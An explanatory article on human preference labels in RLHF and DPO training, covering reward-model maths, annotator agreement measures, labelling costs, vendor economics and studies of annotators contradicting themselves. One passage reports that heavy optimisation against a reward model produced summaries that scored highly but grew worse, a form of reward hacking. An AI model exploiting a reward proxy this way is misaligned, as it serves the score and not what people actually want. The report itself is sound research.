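# The cost and inconsistency of human preference labels in AI alignment training

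## How preference labels are collected and used in training

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt a person judged better. Developers of language models collect these labels in large numbers from annotators, who are usually paid, and then train their models to produce the kind of response that annotators choose. The most common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first use the labels to train a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. They then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. OpenAI used RLHF in 2022 for InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT, and the method is still in use. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a report on one of Nvidia's language models, describes an RLHF stage that uses two collections of human comparisons and a set of synthetic safety data.

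Preference labels are expensive and often inconsistent. Two annotators comparing the same pair of responses frequently choose differently, and one annotator may choose differently the second time. How to handle a disagreement depends on its cause, which is rarely clear from the labels alone.

### Why developers ask for comparisons

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, a number that measures how well the system is doing, but for many goals nobody knows how to write a formula for it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a rough approximation tends to produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what the person wanted. People can demonstrate some tasks instead, but not easily when the robot has many joints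 and a non-human shape. They can still recognise a good attempt, so Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. Each comparison took three to five seconds, and about an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. They also found that in some domains people could give comparisons more easily than absolute scores.

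Developers usually begin by training a language model on ideal answers that people have written. Writing these answers is slow and expensive, and Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that qualities like tone or creativity have no single correct response to imitate. A program can check the answer to a sum but not whether a story is engaging. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, Lambert considers it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write the good one. The advantage of judging over writing probably narrows on specialist material, where judging also takes expertise. For the dataset of over 40,000 comparisons in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) required annotators who judged science questions to have a relevant degree and those who judged code to have work experience in software engineering.

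### From one prompt to an updated model

Liu and colleagues use an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on the responses of many language models. A person asked who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 said that Cyril Ramaphosa was president as of its last update and suggested checking a recent source. The person preferred GPT-4's answer. The prompt and its two responses form a preference pair, and the choice is the preference label. The label doesn't show whether the person chose the answer for its accuracy, its length or its cautious last sentence. It is also purely relative, because, as Lambert notes, one response will still be recorded as "chosen" even if all of them are wrong.

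The two responses here came from unrelated models, but developers generally prefer on-policy data, in which the responses come from the model in training or a close relative. Models phrase things differently, and a reward model is most useful on the kind of text it will have to score. Lambert adds that there is little public documentation of this need. Developers can also get several labels from one prompt. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI had annotators rank between four and nine responses at a time, which yields six pairs for four responses and 36 for nine. These pairs are far from independent. When the researchers shuffled them into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they kept all the pairs from each prompt together.

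The reward model is usually a language model whose last layer the developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers one response:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

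When two responses have equal scores, the predicted chance that a labeler prefers either one is 50%. The chance of preferring the higher-scoring response rises to 73% with a gap of 1 point, 88% with a gap of 2 and 95% with a gap of 3. Adding ten points to every score changes no prediction, so a score only has meaning relative to other scores, like a chess player's Elo rating.

Training adjusts the scores until the formula gives high probability to the labels that annotators actually recorded. The quantity to minimise, the loss, is

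$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $y_w$ is the chosen response, $y_l$ the rejected one, $D$ the set of labelled pairs and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over that set. Suppose the reward model already scores the Ramaphosa answer one point above the Zuma answer. It has given 73% to the recorded label, and the loss on this pair is 0.31. Had the annotator clicked on Zuma, the loss would be 1.31 and the push on the scores nearly three times as strong. Surprising labels move the reward model most, and that holds equally for informative labels and for slips.

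There is some evidence that the formula describes aggregate choices well. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic compared reward models' predicted probabilities with annotators' choices on pairs outside the training data. Models trained on helpfulness labels were very well calibrated, and those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness labels were slightly underconfident. Because this calibration was measured across annotators as a whole, their individual labels could still be quite inconsistent.

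In the last step the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the language model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model it started from, KL measures how far $\pi$ has moved from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away. The penalty is needed because the reward model is only reliable on text resembling its training data. In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) optimised increasingly hard against one reward model. The summaries improved at first and then got worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

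Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a known result: the model that best satisfies the objective above gives each response the probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta} / Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible responses. Solving for the reward gives

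$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The sum $Z(x)$ is very expensive to estimate, but it depends on the prompt alone and is the same for both responses, so it cancels in the score gap. Putting what remains into the Bradley–Terry formula yields a loss on the language model itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad h_\theta(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

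As before, $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the chosen and rejected responses, $D$ is the set of labelled pairs, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The terms $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ are the probabilities that the model in training (with adjustable parameters $\theta$) and the frozen starting model give to a response. The logarithm of their ratio, $h_\theta$, is positive when training has made the response more probable and negative when it has made it less probable, and $\beta$ controls how strongly training penalizes moving away from the starting model. The two models are identical at first, so the predicted probability that the chosen response is preferred is 50% for every pair. With $\beta$ at 0.1, doubling the probability of the chosen response and halving that of the rejected one raises this prediction to about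 53%. DPO is much simpler to run than RLHF, but it relies on the same labels and the same formula, so any flaws in them affect it too.

Some recent pipelines have changed the reward model but kept the human data. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites several studies in which generative reward models, which write an assessment before scoring, generalised better than plain Bradley–Terry models. The generative reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* analyses the strengths and weaknesses of two responses, then scores each for helpfulness and ranks them. Its training data still include human comparisons. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports a reward model trained on 82,000 preference pairs, including two human-annotated sets and some pairs the developers generated with language models.

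### What annotators can answer

The simplest format is a forced choice between two responses, but other formats give annotators more options. Christiano and colleagues let people call two clips tied, which counted as half a vote for each, or incomparable, in which case they discarded the pair. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) had annotators pick the best of four responses.

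Many datasets also record how strong a preference is. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) gave annotators six graded options, from "much better" to "slightly better" in each direction, and a seventh for cases where neither response was valid. They left out a tie option to discourage annotators from staying neutral and to make them look harder at small differences. The drawback is that annotators who see no difference must still record a preference.

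The same annotators rated each response separately on a five-point scale. Ratings are coarse, though they seem more informative than comparisons because they cover single responses and several qualities at once. When two responses had equal helpfulness ratings, annotators still consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time.

Most of this detail is discarded before training. Bai and colleagues collected preference strength, but dropped the comparisons at the weakest setting and treated all the others as binary and equal in weight. Lambert says in a course lecture, *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, that almost everyone reduces comparisons to "chosen" and "rejected" in this way. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues tested whether using preference strength improves reward models. Multiplying the loss on each pair by its strength, from 1 to 3, raised accuracy on RewardBench, a test of reward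 models, from 91.5% to 92.7%. Requiring a wider score gap for stronger preferences left accuracy at 91.5%. The gain was small and measured on a single benchmark, which Nvidia's team later criticised as saturated and flawed.

HelpSteer2-Preference pooled answers from three to five annotators for each pair. The researchers averaged the three closest answers and discarded the pair if those three were more than two points apart. Answers of −3, −1, 2 and 3, for example, disqualified a pair. This rule removed 10% of the tasks, and a further 22% of the samples were dropped because their average rounded to zero. The reward model was therefore not trained on the pairs that annotators disagreed about most.

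### Measuring consistency

The agreement rate is the share of preference pairs on which two annotators choose the same response. With two options, annotators who toss coins will agree half the time, so 50% is the floor and not 0%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Take two annotators who agree on 70% of pairs, each choosing the first response half the time. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. If both chose the first response 80% of the time, chance alone would produce 68% agreement, and the same 70% would be worth a kappa of only 0.06.

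For graded answers, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily. A published kappa depends heavily on which data it describes. HelpSteer2-Preference reports a weighted kappa of 0.489 for the raw answers and 0.878 after the researchers removed outliers and disputed pairs.

Test-retest consistency is how often the same annotator gives the same answer to the same question on a later occasion. It is needed because careless mistakes and real differences in preference can produce the same rate of agreement between annotators. If annotators share the same preferences but each independently makes a mistake on about 18% of pairs, any two of them will agree about 70% of the time. Two annotators who never make mistakes but have opposite preferences on 30% of pairs will also agree 70% of the time. When asked again, the careless annotators would match their own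 earlier answers only about 70% of the time, while the other two would always match theirs. The test does not catch an annotator who misreads the instructions the same way both times.

### What the standard method assumes

Fitting one score to everybody's labels makes sense only if, among other things, annotators have a preference to report. Lambert traces the idea of a single score to the utility theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern (1947), which shows that one number can represent a person's preferences if they satisfy certain conditions, such as transitivity (someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C). In his view, essentially none of these conditions hold in RLHF: preferences drift during labelling, depend on framing, and mix several qualities that one number cannot represent separately.

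The label also has to record that preference. Bai and colleagues told annotators that lying isn't helpful, but they often preferred responses with broken web links. Presumably few would have done so after clicking the links.

Finally, combining labels into one score assumes that people share that score. Ouyang and colleagues found partial support for this assumption. They divided their annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of the groups they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy and those of the group left out with 69.6%. Much of what the models learned was evidently shared, at least among contractors hired for one project, and the researchers described the result as alignment to a specific group of people, not to human values at large. The formula cannot distinguish a mild preference shared by everyone from a strong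 disagreement. If 70 of 100 annotators choose one response, the best-fitting score gap is 0.85, whether all 100 lean mildly towards that response or 70 strongly prefer it and 30 just as strongly prefer the other.

Preference labels can have four different problems. An annotator is unstable if they choose different responses from the same pair at different times. Annotators disagree when two of them give opposite labels to the same pair, whatever the reason. A random error is a label that the annotator would correct on careful reflection, such as one caused by a misplaced click. A real conflict occurs when two annotators have both read carefully and made no mistake, but still want different responses.

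## What preference labels cost and why

A developer that buys human comparisons should expect to spend hundreds of thousands of dollars and sometimes millions, according to Lambert. Most of the money pays for annotators' time. How long they take depends largely on how much they have to read, and their hourly rate depends on the knowledge the task requires. The developer also pays for recruiting and instructing annotators, for having several of them judge the same pair of responses, and for a vendor to organise the work. Some labels are unusable, and the rest lose value as the model changes.

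### How long a comparison takes

Published labelling times range from under a minute to about ten minutes. In a pilot for *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026), annotators who recorded only a numeric preference rated about 90 pairs of code samples an hour, or one every 40 seconds. Participants in *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), a study that simulates individual people's judgements, took about 57 seconds on average, excluding pauses of more than 30 seconds.

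Long material takes much longer to compare. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) timed annotators as they judged long answers to difficult questions about a source document. A plain comparison took them 419 seconds (about seven minutes). For *PlaylistEval* (2026), workers compared answers about very long videos, with median times of 7 to 11 minutes.

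The amount of reading probably explains much of the difference. In HelpSteer3-Preference, by Wang and colleagues, the conversation before the responses averages 2,638 characters and each response averages 1,695. An annotator comparing two responses therefore has about 6,000 characters to read, or roughly 1,000 words. At 240 words a minute, that takes a little over four minutes, not counting time for thinking or fact-checking. Annotators for the older HelpSteer2-Preference had about 3,700 characters to read per pair. The newer project's total is 64% higher, mostly because its conversations are longer.

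Five minutes is therefore a fair assumption for recent general-purpose data. It is too high for short exchanges and too low for long documents.

Asking annotators to explain their choices can multiply the time they take. The code annotators managed only about six pairs an hour when they had to write down their reasons, and the participants in *PERSONAJUDGE* needed about six minutes per item once they also talked through their reasoning. But when CH-Wang and colleagues had annotators mark the passages they liked or disliked and say why, the time rose by just 9%, to 455 seconds. Their annotators already had to read both responses closely to make a choice. The much larger increases in the other two studies may mean that people decide quickly when they don't have to justify their choice. If so, the cheapest comparisons cost less partly because annotators read less carefully.

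### Pay, recruitment and instructions

Researchers pay ordinary annotators modestly. *PlaylistEval* reports an average of $8.23 an hour on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate-speech labelling, paid £9 (about $12) on the survey platform Prolific. The main code task paid €14.

Specialists cost far more. In October 2026 recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys, $170 for condensed matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. At those rates a five-minute judgement costs about $33 from an attorney and $14 from a physicist. Recruiters have to compete with the specialist's regular job. El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei* describes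 a school social worker in Florida who earns as much from 20 hours of AI training work a week as from 40 hours with families. The advertised rates cover all kinds of AI training work and may well be higher than what most people earn.

Location also affects cost. Scale AI, which supplied most of the annotators for HelpSteer3-Preference, sets pay partly by the local cost of living. In that project, 57% of the annotators for general tasks were in the United States, compared with 25% of the code annotators. Another 20% of the code annotators were in India and 15% were in Egypt. Wang and colleagues don't give hourly rates, but hiring engineers in cheaper countries presumably made the code labels cost much less than they would have at American rates.

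Developers have to pay to find out who can do the work before they get usable labels. The code study paid candidates €28 an hour for a 15-minute qualification test, or €7 per candidate, as much as 45 judgements in the main task. In the hate-speech study, a test round and a pilot accounted for 31% of annotators' total pay. Large projects can spread these costs over more labels, but only if annotators stay long enough to produce them. More than 6,400 annotators worked on HelpSteer3-Preference, and its published pairs represent between 121,000 and 202,000 judgements, so the average annotator contributed only about 20 to 30 of them.

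Instructions add to both the preparation and the time each pair takes. Under the guidelines that Wang and colleagues published, annotators first check whether they should reject the task, for instance because it contains personal information or asks for medical advice. Reading a rejected task takes time but yields no label. If they accept the task, they rate each response on five scales, justify each helpfulness rating in 50 to 250 words, and state and explain a preference.

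### A worked budget

Suppose a developer wants labels for 50,000 preference pairs and has three annotators judge each one, at five minutes per judgement. The 150,000 judgements would take 12,500 hours, and pay would come to $312,500 at $25 an hour or $1,875,000 at $150 an hour. These inputs are illustrative assumptions. The lower rate is about twice what the hate-speech study paid, and the higher one falls between the advertised rates for software engineers and physicists.

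Customers pay the vendor's share on top of annotators' pay. Prolific, where researchers design and run the task themselves, charged the hate-speech study a fee of 33% of pay. Vendors that also find and manage specialists keep more. At Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to train and evaluate AI models, contractors receive 60–70% of what customers pay, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*, which again relays Bloomberg. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the news site The Information, puts the contractors' share at about two-thirds and Mercor's gross margin at 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026.

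The vendor's share has to cover recruitment, screening, software and staff. Some of it evidently pays for computing too, since Mercor's chief executive says the company spends three times as much on running AI models as on employee salaries (PYMNTS, *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform*, 2026).

If the vendor keeps a third of the bill, the developer pays 1.5 times what the annotators earn. The table applies this multiplier to the same 150,000 judgements, using the five-minute assumption and four of the published times.

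| Time per judgement | Kind of task | Hours | Bill at $25 an hour | Bill at $150 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 seconds | Code, numeric answer only | 1,667 | $63,000 | $375,000 |
| 57 seconds | Helpfulness or harmlessness | 2,375 | $89,000 | $534,000 |
| 5 minutes | Assumption | 12,500 | $469,000 | $2.81 million |
| 419 seconds | Long answers about a document | 17,458 | $655,000 | $3.93 million |
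| 10 minutes | Code, with written reasons | 25,000 | $938,000 | $5.63 million |

At five minutes per judgement, each pair costs $9.38 with the cheaper annotators and $56.25 with the specialists. In the table, the cost per pair varies fifteenfold with the time per judgement and sixfold with the annotators' pay. Time and pay are likely to rise together, because material that needs an expert is often slow to check.

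Having three people judge every pair triples the cost. With one annotator per pair, the $469,000 bill would fall to $156,000, or the full $469,000 would buy labels for 150,000 different pairs. The developer is choosing between more reliable labels and labels for more pairs. How much reliability the extra judgements add depends on why annotators disagree.

Actual prices can be far lower than in this budget. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a report on a family of open reward models, estimates $0.10 to $0.70 per annotated pair. It used fewer than 20 trained annotators, who took between ten seconds and five minutes per pair. If the five-minute pairs were the ones that cost $0.70, annotators cost $8.40 an hour for those pairs. At these prices, 50,000 pairs would cost between $5,000 and $35,000.

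The estimate is rough, though. The same report says the team produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week and had "fewer than 500K" human-verified pairs. Half a million pairs would have taken more than three years at that pace, so either the real number must have been much smaller or the weekly figure must be incomplete.

The cost per pair in *PlaylistEval* is closer to the worked budget. Three annotators judged each of its 152 pairs, which took 87 hours in total. At $8.23 an hour, that comes to about $4.70 per pair before platform fees.

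### The size of known collections

The best-documented collections are several years old. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT's reward model in 2022 on rankings for about 33,000 prompts. Each prompt had four to nine responses, which gives between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. Ranking saves time because the annotator reads the prompt once and each response is part of several pairs. Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2, an open-weight model it released in 2023. Even at one minute each, those comparisons would take over 23,000 hours.

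HelpSteer3-Preference, released in March 2025, has 40,476 pairs. Lambert counts it among the largest recently released human preference datasets for language models. It is far smaller than Llama 2's collection, but each pair has three to five judgements, and more than half of the pairs needed a scientist, a programmer or someone fluent in a language other than English. At the worked budget's lower rate, the judgements would have cost between $380,000 and $630,000. The actual cost could be higher or lower, because neither the pay nor the time per task is public.

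### Discarded and outdated labels

The budget so far leaves out the pairs that a developer pays for but can't use. Lambert describes a typical small contract, worth about $500,000 over six weeks, in which the vendor delivers labels in weekly batches. In the first weeks, the two sides are still working out the instructions, and the developer can expect to throw away a larger proportion of these batches than of later ones because of quality problems. By week four or five, the new data should be visibly improving the model. If it isn't, an inexperienced team may end up paying for the remaining batches anyway, even though they compare responses from a model it has little confidence in. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on comparisons that were never used to train a final model.

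Vendors cause some of the waste. Lambert describes data companies repeatedly failing to deliver what they had agreed to until customers threatened legal or financial action. He also says vendors often discount the first batches to win customers, so the price of a trial may be a poor guide to the price of later batches.

Filtering out disputed and undecided pairs discards more, about 30% of the total in HelpSteer2-Preference. A loss of that size raises the cost per usable pair in the worked budget from $9.38 to $13.39, or from $56.25 to $80.36 with specialists. The pairs that annotators find hardest to agree on cost at least as much to label as the rest, but they are filtered out before training.

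The surviving labels then become less useful as training changes how the language model writes. Its responses gradually stop resembling the ones that annotators compared, and the developer needs fresh on-policy data. Lambert cites the 14 stages of data collection for Llama 2 as an example but gives no price. In the worked budget, replacing all 50,000 pairs once would double the bill, but a developer may not need to replace them all, since labels for a model similar to the current one should keep some of their value.

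Renewing the labels also creates a scheduling problem. Vendors assign their annotators weeks or months ahead, particularly in demanding fields such as mathematics and coding, so a developer that wants to collect the data later often can't postpone. If its training software isn't ready when the batches arrive, the data may be out of date by the time it can use them. Human-written example answers are less affected because developers use them at the start of training, before the model has its own style for the data to match.

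Public datasets are free, but they are off-policy for almost everyone. The responses in HelpSteer3-Preference came from 17 models that were popular in August 2024, and under its guidelines annotators judged whether responses were outdated as of July 2024. A reward model trained on this dataset today therefore learns to compare older models' responses using facts from mid-2024. According to Lambert, many new teams use reward models that others have trained, or replace human labels with AI labels, which cost far less.

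### Human data compared with computing power

Zhu and Kang estimate in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that data labelling cost about 3.1 times as much as computing power in 2024. Their labelling figure is the total estimated revenue of large data vendors, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox. Their computing figure is the total reported cost of training leading models released that year, such as GPT-4o, Llama 3.1-405B and DeepSeek-V3.

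The two totals measure different things. Vendor revenue includes every product the companies sold to every customer, whether or not the work went into one of the selected models. The computing total covers only the final training run of each model, as Zhu and Kang acknowledge, and leaves out earlier research and the cost of building data centres. Both choices push the ratio up. Vendor revenue also leaves out what developers spend on annotators they hire directly, which pushes the ratio down by a smaller amount. The comparison shows that human work of all kinds had become a large expense relative to a final training run, but not that human data costs more than all the computing a developer needs to produce a model.

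Zhu and Kang also report that labelling costs grew by a factor of 88 between 2023 and 2024, and attribute most of this to Mercor. That seems unlikely to be true of the whole market. Scale AI had revenue of about $870 million in 2024, so Mercor, which was growing from $1 million toward $100 million a year, could not have had much effect on the total. The figure may be an average of the vendors' growth rates that isn't weighted by company size.

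Zhu and Kang's two case studies depend almost entirely on an assumed price of $100 for each example labelled by a person. MiniMax-M1 used about 140,000 training examples and $500,000 of computing power. At the assumed price, labelling those examples would cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the computing. For SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, labelling 600 examples would cost $60,000, compared with $360 for computing.

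Zhu and Kang point out that human data would still cost more than computing in both cases if the price they use were ten times too high. For MiniMax-M1 that margin is fairly narrow. At the worked budget's $9.38 per label, human data would cost 2.6 times as much as the computing, and at *Skywork-Reward-V2*'s upper figure of 70 cents, it would cost only a fifth as much. These prices may also be the wrong ones to use, because they are for preference labels, and Zhu and Kang have in mind examples with verifiable answers, which can take an expert much longer to produce.

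Vendor revenue has grown since then. Weinberg and Hornstein report in *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* that Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of it came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. If two-thirds of the total went to contractors, they received about $410 million. Other vendors are growing quickly too. Inc. Russia, citing TechCrunch, reports annualised gross revenue of $500 million for Micro1 and more than $1 billion for Handshake.

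These sums don't measure spending on preference labels, because they cover other kinds of work. The social worker in El Cronista's article is on a team that writes tasks for a model, such as drawing up a pupil's developmental history from fictional case notes. A second team reviews the model's answers, and a third adds further information for training. Other contractors write demonstrations or the rubrics that developers use to score responses. Micro1 also earns revenue from recordings of people handling objects at home, which robotics companies use for training, and from video descriptions generated without annotators.

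Demand appears to be moving further away from comparisons. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese account of the industry, describes a shift from labelling to tasks, simulated environments and programs that check whether a model has succeeded. Buyers there reportedly pay 1,000 to 3,000 yuan for a single record of a user's actions, far more than any price above for an ordinary comparison. Mercor bought Deeptune, a start-up that designs training environments, in July 2026.

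None of the reported vendor figures separates comparisons from the vendors' other work. The leading developers don't publish how many human comparisons they buy, what they pay for each one or how many they discard. Lambert adds that the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown, so even a reliable price per comparison would not be enough to calculate what those models' preference data cost.

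## When one annotator contradicts themselves

People often fail to repeat their own preference labels. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use stored information about a person, participants compared pairs of responses to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%.

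If anything, the conditions favoured consistency, because the questions were the participants' own and the researchers had chosen pairs whose responses differed substantially. But some of the 24 failures may not be reversals. Participants used a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle, so anyone who moved from a preference to a tie also counted as inconsistent. If all 24 were reversals caused by independent slips, annotators would be making slips in 20% of their judgements.

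Participants kept their original preference in 34 of the 46 comparisons (73.9%) where they had first called it strong, and in 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had called it slight. A gap in that direction is expected, but with so few comparisons it could easily be chance. The overall rate has a 95% interval of about 57% to 77% if the 75 comparisons are treated as independent, and the true interval is wider because only ten people made them.

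### Four explanations for a changed answer

The annotator may have made a mistake, such as misreading a response. They may have had no opinion and answered only because the task required it, which survey researchers call a non-attitude. They may have formed a preference while answering, based on whatever the question brought to mind. Or they may have changed their mind.

The idea of non-attitudes comes from the political scientist Philip Converse. In 1964 he reported that, on several issues, people's answers to the same political question at different times were only weakly correlated. According to Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, he concluded that many respondents had no stable opinion to report and answered more or less at random. Later survey researchers suggested that such people answer anyway to be cooperative or to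 avoid looking ignorant. Adding an "I don't know" option to a survey dramatically changes the distribution of answers.

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people construct a preference when asked for one, using the considerations that seem relevant at the time, rather than consulting a complete ranking in their heads. One sign of this is the preference reversal, which he and Sarah Lichtenstein had described in 1971, in which people choose one option over another but put a higher number on the one they turned down. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1981 that wording alone can change a choice. In a standard example, people respond differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% mortality rate, although the two mean the same thing.

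A constructed preference, unlike a non-attitude, still contains some information, because the considerations behind it are the annotator's own. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses response A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and that training on that preference can be reasonable.

Two conflicting answers aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, but further questions can help. If asked again, an annotator who has changed their mind should repeat the new answer, while one with no opinion could give either answer. An annotator who slipped will usually correct the label when they see it again. A constructed preference may look stable until the wording, order or format of the question changes.

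### Contradictory ratings in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in two existing datasets. In PRISM, participants scored model responses, and in *PluriHarms* (2026), annotators in the United States rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers searched for pairs of very similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They found that 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

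These figures probably overstate how often people contradicted themselves. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 also had identical responses, so in about half of the pairs the annotator was scoring two different texts. The rate also depends heavily on which pairs are counted. In an appendix that uses the same similarity threshold, 55% of 43,933 candidate pairs in PRISM are inconsistent.

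The 673 observations in PluriHarms come from only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged that in four of those pairs the two prompts deserved different ratings. In one such pair, the first prompt asks how a school records grades and the second asks what personal details it keeps. The researchers' stricter analysis counts an observation as strongly inconsistent only if the annotator rated equivalent prompts more than 30 points apart, or rated the milder prompt more than 15 points above the worse one. Of the 673 observations, 78 (11.6%) met that standard. In the most extreme case, an annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rewording of it.

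The closest thing to a retest in this work is a set of 44 cases from PRISM in which someone gave different scores to exactly the same response from the same model. The gaps ranged from 15 to 90 points and averaged 35. The researchers sorted the cases by their likely cause:

| Classification | Cases | Example | Scores from one annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
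| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artifact (task confusion or inattention) | 4 | The model repeats the user's question | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | The model agrees that someone who leads an insurrection can't be a good person | 63, 85 |

Ghafouri and colleagues couldn't observe what annotators were thinking, so they inferred these causes from the content. They chose "non-attitude" when they could see no plausible reason for anyone to have a preference. All 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, ended up in that category. The researchers take this as support for their scheme, but they had already used the type of content to assign the categories.

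Many of the 25 non-attitudes could just as well be mistakes. One annotator scored an accurate answer about geocaching at 89 and then at 15. This person probably misread the answer once, rather than having no view on whether an accurate answer was any good. The sample also includes only people who contradicted themselves, so it can't show how often annotators gave the same response the same score.

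Ratings may also make annotators look less consistent than they would be in comparisons. Someone who scores every greeting at 10 one day and 100 the next is useless as a rater, but might still choose the same one each time when comparing two.

### The effect of removing inconsistent annotators

The most striking result in *Position* is that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's harm judgement on 18.6% of the prompts in PluriHarms. The filter relies on a ratio that Ghafouri and colleagues calculated for each annotator $a$ and each theme $t$, such as privacy or self-harm:

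$$\text{inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\text{variance of } a\text{'s ratings within theme } t}{\text{expected variance of random sets of } a\text{'s ratings}}$$

A ratio near 1 means the annotator's ratings vary as much within the theme as across randomly chosen prompts. Annotators with ratios below the median rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than those with ratios above it. The researchers conclude that inconsistency is biased towards permissive judgements and won't average out like ordinary noise.

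However, the ratio compares ratings of different prompts, so it doesn't measure contradiction. Suppose two annotators rate five privacy prompts of increasing seriousness. The first gives all five a 95 and has a ratio of zero. The second gives them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, which have a variance of 800. If random sets of the second annotator's ratings have a variance of 1,000, the ratio is 0.8, even though this annotator drew sensible distinctions and never contradicted themselves. The ratio can therefore make strict annotators look consistent because they rate everything in a theme near the top of the scale. That might explain much of the 13-point gap.

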